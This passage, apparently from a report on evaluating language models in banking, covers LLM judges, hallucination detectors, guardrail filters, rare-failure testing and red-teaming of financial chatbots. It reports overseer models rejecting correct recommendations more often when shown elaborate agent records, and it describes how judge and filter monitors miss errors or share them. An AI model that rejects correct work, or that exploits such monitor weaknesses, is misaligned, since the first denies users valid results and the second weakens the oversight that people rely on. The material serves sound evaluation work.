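Suppose the judge passes 90% of complaint summaries, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%. The true pass rate is then (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. Of 1,000 summaries, about 862 are good and 138 are bad. The judge passes 98% of the good ones (845) and 40% of the bad ones (55), for a total of 900. Using the judge's pass rate, the bank would have reported 100 bad summaries instead of 138.

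With these figures, the judge overstates quality when fewer than about 95% of summaries are good. Above that level, it understates quality, because the few good summaries it fails outnumber the bad ones it passes.

The correction adds uncertainty because the bank has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human grades. If *p* is the observed pass rate among *n* summaries, *t* the corrected rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ good summaries, and *q*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ bad ones, then approximately

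standard error of *t* = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 summaries, and the bank measured its error rates on 150 good summaries and 50 bad ones. Corrected for those errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is about 81% to 92%. The uncorrected interval, 88% to 92%, is much narrower but excludes the best estimate of 86%. Having the judge grade a million summaries would narrow the corrected interval only from ±5.6 percentage points to ±4.6, because the uncertainty about the judge's error rates would remain.

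If people graded 200 new summaries instead, the interval would be about 4.8 points either way. So for a single measurement, the judge in this example adds nothing useful to the human grades it needs. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity helps only if both are at least about 85%, even with unlimited outputs to grade. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat the same number of human grades. The small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

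The judge becomes worthwhile when the bank can reuse the calibration. The bank could then grade every month's summaries using the same measured error rates, whereas a purely human estimate needs 200 new grades each time. The correction still works if the share of good summaries changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Some other corrections don't work when that share changes. In the calibration sample, where a quarter of the summaries were bad, 88% of the summaries the judge passed and 9% of those it failed were good. Applying these two percentages to the new summaries would put the share of good summaries at 80% instead of 86%.

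Changes in the kind of error are more dangerous. Suppose a vendor's update leaves the true pass rate at 86% but replaces invented payments, which the judge usually catches, with omissions, which it usually misses. If specificity falls from 60% to 40%, the judge will pass about 93% of summaries. The formula, still using the old specificity, will estimate a true pass rate of 91%, and the bank will report a false improvement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the judge's behaviour changes in this way, for example because the new outputs are longer or in another style. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long outputs. The bank also needs some fresh human grades after each update.

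### Judges that reject correct work

Model judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models as overseers that had to accept or reject another assistant's recommendation. Many AI agents attach a record of the steps they claim to have taken, and the researchers tested whether an impressive record would lead an overseer to approve bad work.

All 19 tasks are restaurant choices built from Yelp reviews, though the researchers call them compliance tasks. A user asks, for instance, for a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets all the criteria or breaks exactly one. If it breaks one, a review revealing the problem is always shown. The record has four levels, from no record to a step-by-step account that claims a special check of the criterion at issue.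 In half of the cases, each review carries a label naming its restaurant. The researchers analysed 4,551 judgments.

The overseers caught between 99.3% and 100% of errors at each level, but the elaborate records led three of them to reject correct recommendations more often.

| Correct recommendations rejected | No record | Most elaborate record | No record, reviews labelled | Most elaborate record, reviews labelled |
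|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, two Claude Opus models went from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases small enough to be due to chance. In about 60% of the wrong rejections without labels, the overseer cited difficulty telling which restaurant a review described. With labels, that complaint disappeared, but the other rejections still increased with the length of the record. In many of them, the overseer counted a criterion as failed when no review explicitly confirmed it.

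Without labels, the detailed record raised the share of correct recommendations that the five overseers rejected from 39% to 60%. Half of the recommendations in the experiment were bad, so this increase looks less serious than it would in a bank where most outputs are correct. If 900 of 1,000 outputs were correct, the number of correct ones sent back would rise from about 350 to 540, while the detailed record would prevent only one or two missed errors.

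The result should transfer only partly to other work. When a complaint summary omits a death, no accompanying review points out the omission, so the near-perfect detection rate probably would not hold. The record's effect on how strictly the judge grades is more likely to carry over, and a bank can test for it by showing its judge the same correct outputs with and without the agent's account of its work.

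A judge's own confidence is an unreliable way to filter out its bad verdicts. When Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected a recommendation, it reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100, against 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was lower for wrong rejections, at 75.6 against 91.3. Jin, Tao and colleagues (*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, 2026) likewise found that GPT-4's agreement with people did not always rise with its estimated confidence. They train a separate model on human-labelled cases to predict when the judge will agree with people. A bank could then accept only the verdicts most likely to be right and send the rest to staff.

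### Why a second model is not an independent check

Adding another judge helps less than it seems to, because judges can make the same mistakes. If two judges each miss 40% of bad summaries and their errors are independent, both will miss only 16% of them. If they miss the same summaries, both will still miss 40%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. One of its data sets covers 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a judge model from another vendor therefore reduces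 the risk that it shares the errors of the model it grades, but does not remove it, and the risk may grow as models improve.

The researchers then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key. A model that made the same mistake as the judge got credit for it, so judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answer was wrong. A bank that upgrades its summarising tool but keeps an old judge could see the better tool score worse for the same reason.

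Because errors are correlated, a judge's specificity also depends on which model it is grading. A figure measured on one vendor's summaries may be too high for a model that tends to make the same mistakes as the judge. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to calibrate each combination of judge and model separately.

They found a similar pattern in hiring, where 20 models rated 1,800 combinations of résumé and job description. The models tended to rate the same applicants too high or too low compared with human ratings. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd rating by a person makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

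In their simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and should have ranked low everywhere. But a suitable applicant whom the models misjudge may not get a second opinion by applying to another employer that uses a different model.

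## Detecting unsupported statements in a single answer

An LLM judge can show that about 14% of a tool's summaries are bad without reliably identifying which ones. But before a credit memo goes to the loan committee, the bank needs to know whether that memo contains a false statement. Detectors built for this purpose examine one answer at a time and flag it, cut part of it or hold it for human review.

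Take one sentence from a memo about a small manufacturer: "Revenue grew 8% to $54 million in 2025, with an operating margin of 12%." The operating margin is operating income divided by revenue. The company's filing, which the model had in its prompt, contains these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50.0 million | $54.0 million |
| Operating income | $6.0 million | $5.4 million |

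The margin in 2025 was 10%. The 12% is the 2024 figure, so the committee would not learn that profits had fallen. The filing contains the right figures, so software can check the sentence against them.

### Checking each claim against its source

A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. Entailment detectors split an answer into single claims and check whether the source entails each one. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes one such detector for company filings.

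Their software would first split the memo sentence into three claims: revenue was $54 million, it grew by 8%, and the margin was 12%. It would then sort each claim into one of six types, such as numbers, dates or computed figures, and look for a matching passage or table cell. Finally, it would mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

The sorting matters for the margin because the filing never states one, so a detector that only compares sentences has nothing to check the 12% against. For computed figures, the software picks one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from the table and redoes the calculation, allowing 0.5% for rounding. Here it would get 5.4/54 = 10% and mark the claim as contradicted. It can then delete the claim or write a replacement that cites the table cell. Deleting is safer, since 4.1% of the rewritten claims in one check contained new errors.

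On answers to 1,200 questions about filings, the detector had a precision of 92.7%, meaning that this share of the claims it flagged really were unsupported. Its recall, the share of unsupported claims that it flagged, was 90.2%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guo and colleagues tested a detector they had built themselves and trained on 3,200 financial examples. It scored 91.4%, while five older detectors scored between 73% and 79%. When they gave two of the older detectors some financial data as well, their own still scored about 10 to 12 points higher.

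The detector is weakest when a wrong value is close to the right one. Recall fell to 71.4% for errors within 5% of the correct value, such as revenue of $56 million instead of $54 million. Hedged wording like "approximately" caused about half of the false alarms.

In a four-week trial, 24 analysts put 1,847 queries to the system and reported 27 errors it had missed. More than half were figures computed from inputs that were not in the retrieved text. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the analysts could only report errors they noticed. A "supported" verdict means only that the claim matches the retrieved document. If the manufacturer later restated its 2025 income, the detector would keep marking the old figure as supported until the search found the new one.

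### Comparing several answers

Another approach needs no source document. The software sends the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. Five requests for the 2025 margin might return "12%", "12 percent", "About 12%", "11.1%" and "10%".

No two of these match character for character, although three mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before it measures the disagreement. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, which another language model can check. In its simplest form, the measure is

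*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Here the groups contain three, one and one answers, so *H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five different ones would give ln 5 = 1.61. A limit of 0.6 would tolerate one dissenting answer out of five, which gives 0.50, but would flag this sentence.

If the model reads the 2024 column every time, all five answers will be 12% and the entropy will be zero. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how common such consistent mistakes are. Three small open models answered about 6,100 numerical questions about company filings. They then answered every question they had got wrong, and a sample of the others, eight more times.

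| Model | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers that all eight repeats confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 13% |

Comparing answers works tolerably for Llama, whose mistakes vary from run to run. It misses most of Qwen's errors at any cutoff, because they look exactly like the answers Qwen reliably gets right. Qwen was also the most accurate of the three, so a bank shouldn't assume that a better model will be easier to check this way.

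### Reading the model's internal states

While a model writes, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small statistical model that reads these numbers and estimates whether the answer is right. Wang takes the lists from a layer two thirds of the way through the network and averages them over all the tokens in the answer. If the averaged list is **h**, the probe computes

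estimated probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training on answers that somebody has already graded. For the memo sentence, the probe might return 0.35, and a bank with a minimum of 0.5 would flag the sentence. The calculation takes almost no time, whereas comparing answers requires the model to write several.

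Wang scored the detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. Among the answers that all eight repeats confirmed, the probes scored 70% to 77%. The best signals from the models' outputs, such as token probabilities or the model's own assessment of its answer, scored 55% to 62%.

The probes therefore find some of the consistent mistakes that comparing answers cannot, but their scores overstate how well they do this. In a pilot, Wang trained a probe on an untrained network with random weights, and it still reached 63%, apparently by picking up surface features of the text, so 63% is a fairer baseline than 50%. The probes' lead over the other signals was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs, and smaller where the model had read the wrong line or period, as in the memo.

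A probe trained on one set of financial questions also lost 7 to 16 points when tested on another set, often performing worse than the simple output signals. A bank would have to grade new answers and retrain the probe for each task. It would also need access to the model's internals, which vendors of rented models rarely give. Wang tested only numerical answers and models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the results could differ for free text and larger models.

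### Withholding claims to meet an error limit

All these methods produce a score, and the bank still has to decide which scores are too low. Conformal methods set the cut-off so that the error rate stays below a level chosen in advance. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the idea to text by deleting the least certain claims. If a bank wants at most 10% of its memos to contain a false claim, it would proceed as follows:

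1. Analysts take 99 past memos and mark every claim as true or false.
2. Software gives each claim a confidence score, for example the share of repeated answers that agree with it.
3. For each memo, the software finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. It sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *n* is the number of memos, *α* is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 99 and *α* = 10%, that is the 90th.
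5. In every new memo, it deletes all claims that score below this cut-off.

If the 90th cut-off is 0.80 and the three claims about the manufacturer score 0.97, 0.94 and 0.60, the memo will omit the third claim, which is about the margin, and read "Revenue grew 8% to $54 million in 2025".

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. The new memo also has a lowest safe cut-off, although nobody knows it yet. If the new memo is like the old ones, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is a 90% chance that it takes one of the lowest 90, and in that case 0.80 is high enough to remove every false claim. So

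P(all remaining claims are correct) ≥ 1 − *α*

The new memo must be "like the old ones" in the sense that the cases are exchangeable, so shuffling the 99 old memos and the new one would not change the probability of any result. The method needs no assumption about how the language model works or how good the confidence scores are, because using bad scores only makes the method delete more statements.

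Ordinary business changes can break exchangeability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists differently phrased questions and a change of model among the possible causes. A bank might also calibrate the method on memos about manufacturers and then start lending to biotech firms, whose filings are harder to summarise. If 25% of the new memos need a cut-off above 0.80, 25% will contain a false claim instead of 10%. The software would not reveal this, so analysts have to keep marking claims in a sample of recent memos.

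Even when nothing changes, the 10% is an average. If four out of five memos are simple, false claims could remain in 5% of the simple memos and 30% of the complicated ones. The true error rate for a given cut-off also depends on which 99 memos happened to be chosen for calibration. It could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%, and only a larger calibration sample would narrow that range.

The guarantee covers false statements but not omissions, so an empty memo counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto report that with GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct answers on one set of factual questions from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. But the claims it deletes may be the ones the committee needs, such as the operating margin.

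Deletion works badly for short answers too. If a customer asks for the late payment fee and the only claim in the answer is "$35", deleting it leaves nothing. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) proposes making such a claim less specific instead, for example "between $30 and $40". When claims build on one another, deleting one can also make the next unclear. A sentence that begins "At that margin" makes no sense if the sentence stating the margin has been removed. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) addresses this by favouring whole answers whose claims all score well. These answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially where the claims depended heavily on one another.

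### Errors that escape

Credit memos often draw on filings of a hundred pages or more. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests hallucination detectors on such documents. Each item has a question, an answer that is either right or hallucinated, and an excerpt from a US company or fund filing. The excerpts start at about 500 tokens and grow to as many as 30,000, with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end.

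Detection got worse as the excerpts grew. On the short excerpts, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had an F1 score of 88.2%, according to Thrift (2026) in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a post on an accounting software blog. A model with 7 billion parameters did only slightly better than guessing. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest, at 91.6%, but its result is hard to interpret because it had also written the test answers.

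Hallucinated answers in the test are longer on average than correct ones, a flaw that could inflate any detector's score. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, examined 15,443 pairs of answers from the test and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35. From the distributions they report, a rule that flagged every answer of 55 words or more would be right about 75% of the time without using the filing.

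Chen and colleagues then generated nine kinds of hallucinations, confirmed them with a separate check and ran an ordinary language-model detector on them. The table shows how many the detector missed.

| Kind of error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Invented or wrong regulatory requirement | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong person or company | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
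| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |
| Errors in the style of the original test | 46.8% |

For most kinds of error, answers were harder to catch the more they differed from the correct one. The detector was good at spotting a single altered figure in an otherwise correct sentence but poor at spotting a plausible argument that the filing didn't support. Credit memos contain many such arguments, for instance about why margins will recover.

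Chen and colleagues also present an improved detector with an accuracy of 95.6%, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work in live use. Its prompt includes the correct answer, which a bank would not have, and about 89% of the test answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have been about 89% accurate.

Some small wording errors are much harder to detect than others. In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into half of 808 sample conversations based on Korean financial documents. Some errors changed a qualifier such as "only", "minimum" or "within". Others swapped a financial term for a similar one, such as "credit loan" for "mortgage loan". As the Qwen3 detectors grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters, they missed fewer altered qualifiers and wrong numbers, but they improved very little on financial terms. A careful reader can notice that a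 permission to pay dividends has lost its "only if", but needs to know finance to notice the wrong type of loan.

Detection rates also depend on which model writes the errors. GPT-5 detected 82% of answers that did not address the question when GPT-4o wrote them, but 41% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, because Gemini answered a different question using true facts from the same document. A vendor that tests its detector on obvious errors can therefore report a very high score.

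Detectors can also penalise an assistant for declining to answer when the documents do not contain the answer, which is what a bank wants it to do. GPT-5 classified these refusals as correct only 35% of the time. An assistant that declines to answer might therefore be flagged more often than one that guesses.

Cho and colleagues got better results by training a small model on 2,624 examples. It sorted 89.6% of the samples correctly into four classes, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. But the errors in its training data were inserted by nearly the same procedure as those in the test, so part of its lead may not carry over to natural mistakes.

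Experts also confirmed 224 hallucinations from a chatbot in use at a Korean financial firm. The most common were invented details (73) and answers to questions that the documents didn't cover (65). Only 11 were wrong financial terms, and one was an altered qualifier. Altered qualifiers may be rare in practice, or the experts may have overlooked them too.

### False alarms and the threshold for review

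How useful a detector is depends on how common errors are. On the Korean test, GPT-5 flagged 77.5% of the wrong answers and about 11% of the correct ones. If *b* is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong is

0.775*b* / (0.775*b* + 0.11(1 − *b*))

The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers. Half of the answers in the test were wrong, while Cho and colleagues estimate that about 22% of the Korean chatbot's answers are wrong. The last row assumes a much better tool.

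| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 388 | 112 | 55 | 88% |
| 22% | 170 | 50 | 86 | 67% |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 108 | 13% |

With the best tool, an analyst would check about 124 answers to find 16 errors. With about seven false alarms for every real one, she may well start to dismiss alarms without reading the source. The detector is as good as before, but there are now so many correct answers that the 11% it wrongly flags outnumber the errors.

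Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. Wang's results for Qwen3-8B show this trade-off. They cover answers that all repeats had confirmed, 23% of which were wrong. When the probe flagged the most suspicious 5% of these answers, 79% of the flagged answers were wrong, but it caught only 17% of the errors. When it flagged 30%, it caught 60% of the errors, but fewer than half of the flagged answers were wrong.

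If the score is a reliable probability, the bank can derive the threshold from costs. Sending an answer to a person pays off when

probability of an error > cost of a review / (cost of a missed error × share of errors the reviewer catches)

If a review costs $4, a missed error costs $200 and the reviewer catches every error, the threshold for review is a 2% chance of error. If she catches only half of them, the threshold rises to 4%. The cost of a missed error varies by claim, so a bank might reasonably check the operating margin in a credit memo at a much lower chance of error than the name of the borrower's head office.

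Many banks will instead start from the number of reviewers they have. In Wang's test, staff who could review 20% of Qwen's answers would have seen 45% of the errors if they used the probe to choose which answers to review, 37% if they used the model's ratings of its own answers, and 20% if they chose at random. Even with the probe, more than half of the errors would have gone out unreviewed.

A bank can also use two thresholds. It releases answers with low suspicion scores, sends those in the middle to an analyst and blocks the rest. The analyst can work faster if the alarm includes the reason for it. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, analysts particularly valued messages that showed the figure in the answer beside the figure in the source. For the memo, the message could read "Memo: 12%. Filing: 5.4/54 = 10%", which takes seconds to check.

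### Input and output filters

Guardrails are instructions or filters meant to prevent or block unacceptable inputs or outputs. An instruction in the prompt, such as "Use only figures from the filing", is the easiest kind to add, but the model may not follow it. Researchers measured the effect of one such instruction in a hiring experiment described later.

Filters are separate software, so they work whether or not the model follows its instructions. An input filter examines a request before it reaches the model. It can remove card numbers, reject questions about another customer's account or block text that tries to override the bank's instructions. An output filter examines the answer before anyone sees it. Simple ones check for banned phrases or missing disclaimers, while others use a trained classifier to detect insults or investment advice.

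An entailment detector can also serve as an output filter, but it adds some delay. The system by Guo and colleagues handled 95% of queries within 3.8 seconds, which hardly matters for a credit memo but is noticeable in a chat. Combining filters also increases false alarms. Five independent filters that each block 1% of good answers would together block 4.9% of them.

Most filters check only the text they are given, so they miss problems that lie outside it, including some of the worst. If the memo correctly reports the manufacturer's revenue but omits that the company broke the terms of its last loan, every sentence will pass an entailment check, and a filter for offensive language will flag nothing. These filters also cannot determine whether the bank should have refused the loan, or whether it would have treated a similar borrower the same way.

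## How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Some failures are so serious that a bank wants to know before launch whether they happen even once in 10,000 conversations. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about loans must never tell a customer that the bank will approve her application, because she might then turn down another lender or sign a contract for a house. If the bank runs 300 test conversations and finds no such promise, the true failure rate could still be much higher than one in 10,000.

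### A test with no failures

If the chatbot makes a false promise in a share *p* of all conversations, one conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the test would have been more than 95%.

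| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | False promises in 100,000 conversations at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 994 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10 |

After 300 clean tests, the chatbot could still make nearly 1,000 false promises in 100,000 conversations. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean tests. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about three years.

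The limit is an upper bound, and the true failure rate may be zero. A chatbot that fails on average once in 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the rate the bank allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tests. If it does fail, the bank can still calculate a limit using the exact binomial method that *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies to LLM judges. With one failure, the bank would need about 47,400 tests in total to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

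A bank has to fix the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps testing after each failure until the result looks good, it will understate the risk. Testers who want to decide when to stop as they go need a stricter limit, like the one *CITE* (2026) derives from the same formula.

### Repeats, new customers and missed errors

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. The bank might reach 300 tests by asking 30 questions ten times each. If the chatbot's answer to a question is either always safe or always unsafe, the nine repeats add nothing, and the limit is 9.5%, the same as for 30 tests. Answers usually vary somewhat between runs, so the real limit would be between 9.5% and the limit for 300 independent tests.

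Failures tend to cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in a few school maths problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of one small model's errors occurred when the water part of the ratio was 1, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. Taking a majority vote over more runs strengthened the clustering because it removed random errors and left the systematic ones.

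For the calculation to hold, the test cases also have to resemble the conversations customers will have. Suppose the chatbot passes all 29,956 tests, which were based on last year's conversations, and the bank then launches a new type of loan. If 2% of conversations are about the new loan and the chatbot makes a false promise in 5% of those, it will make 100 false promises in 100,000 conversations, ten times the limit.

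Finally, the number of tests depends on how many failures the grader catches. If it catches only 60%, like the LLM judge in the earlier example, the bank needs about 49,900 clean tests instead of 29,956. If the grader also rejects 2% of good answers, the original 29,956 tests would produce about 600 false alarms, and a person would have to check them all before the bank could call the result clean.

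### Testing the risky cases more heavily

The bank needs far fewer tests if it can name the risky cases in advance. Suppose the chatbot makes false promises only when a customer asks about a pending application, which happens in 2% of conversations. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then equals 1 in 200 among these conversations, and ruling that out takes 598 tests without a failure.

The saving depends on knowing that the other 98% of conversations are safe, which the test cannot establish. Another 300 clean tests on those conversations would still leave a limit of about 1% on their failure rate. The bank needs a separate reason to believe they are safe, such as software that blocks any mention of approval unless the customer has a pending application. The sorting also has to be accurate. If the bank's software misses one pending application in ten, 0.2% of all conversations go untested,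 and the chatbot could make a false promise in every one of them, or 200 in every 100,000 conversations.

When nobody knows which inputs are risky, software can search for them. Kim and colleagues start with random inputs, shift the sample step by step towards those that cause failures, and then weight each failure to correct for the shift. If a type of question makes up 1% of real use but half of the test, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, this method matched the precision of random sampling with 156 times fewer runs. But the software can't shift the sample towards failures until it has found the first few.

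*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failure rates with fewer tests by making failures more common. The method takes a model that has had extra safety training, reverses and exaggerates the effect of that training until the model fails often, and then calculates back to the real rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, it could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. It requires the full token probabilities of the model before and after the safety training, which a bank that rents its model usually cannot get.

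### Forecasting failures from near misses

A prompt that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting an unsafe one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it for every prompt in a test, for example by running the prompt many times, and then forecast how high it will be for the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

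The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. If *q* is the elicitation probability, each prompt gets the score

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *q*)

For many distributions, the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

ln(share of prompts that score above *ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a false promise, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. −ln *q* falls by a quarter from the first point to the second, and the straight line implies that it falls by a quarter again each time the prompts become ten times rarer.

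| Share of prompts | −ln *q* | Chance of a false promise (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The bank would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce a false promise about 2% of the time, even if it had seen no false promises in an ordinary test.

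Jones and colleagues' main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Errors were much smaller in a later experiment that measured how often a model's full answers contained useful instructions.

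They forecast only for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and they always drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

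A forecast can be too low because the test contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of prompt. If such prompts make up 0.3% of the total, a test of 44 prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of 891 will probably include at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself until its worst failures fit the line better, but most banks that rent a model cannot do this either.

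A simpler option is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the failures. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the test software didn't match the live system.

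A bank could also replay last month's customer questions, if it has enough of them. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

### Red teaming and lists of harms

A red team, which deliberately looks for failures, first needs a list of what counts as a failure. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues drew up such a list at the financial data company Bloomberg in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025). They started with the legal duties of firms that invest for clients, firms that arrange trades, and technology vendors that serve both. These duties include protecting confidential information, communicating fairly with clients and preventing market abuse. They then compared these duties with existing lists of harms for general chatbots.

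The resulting list has 14 categories. Some, such as offensive language and the disclosure of personal data, would appear on almost any list, but others are specific to finance. For example, an answer about whether to buy a share could fall under the "impartiality" category even if it is polite and accurate. One general standard allows financial advice with a disclaimer, but Gehrmann and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy the rules for a broker. Their list doesn't focus on consumer finance, so a lender would have to add entries such as false promises of approval and made-up reasons for a refusal.

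The data came from four red-teaming events that tested several systems that answer financial questions. The participants had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and all were trained on the list. This mix makes sense because security specialists know how people get round a system's instructions and finance staff know which answers would break a rule. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 inputs and 772 of the 7,340 outputs as unsafe.

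General-purpose filters missed most of these. Llama Guard 3 flagged 22% of the unsafe inputs and 12% of the unsafe outputs, and adding the financial categories to its instructions barely helped. ShieldGemma, given the same categories, caught 35% of the unsafe inputs but also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions. Newer filters may do better, but a bank should test them on its own list of harms before relying on them.

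The 772 unsafe outputs are 10.5% of the total, but we can infer almost nothing from this figure about ordinary use, because the participants were trying to cause failures. The counts for each category also depend on what participants chose to try. Annotators found only 10 discriminatory inputs, because the organisers had not targeted that category and participants were reluctant to write them.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that, for software in general, a counterexample shows that failure is possible but not whether the failure rate is acceptable. If a red team gets five false promises out of the loan chatbot in an afternoon, the bank needs to fix something, but the rate among ordinary customers could still be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If the team finds no failures, the bank can't use the 3/*n* rule, because the team's prompts are not a random sample of customers'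 questions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two approaches by searching for severe failures while tracking how probable the prompts are. However, these probabilities are for prompts that software generates from random numbers, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

The failure rate among ordinary customers matters less for deliberate misuse, because anyone who finds a prompt that works can repeat and share it. The bank should also keep the prompts that caused failures and add them to the tests it repeats after every change of model, as Payzun and colleagues recommend.

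### When the model recognises the test

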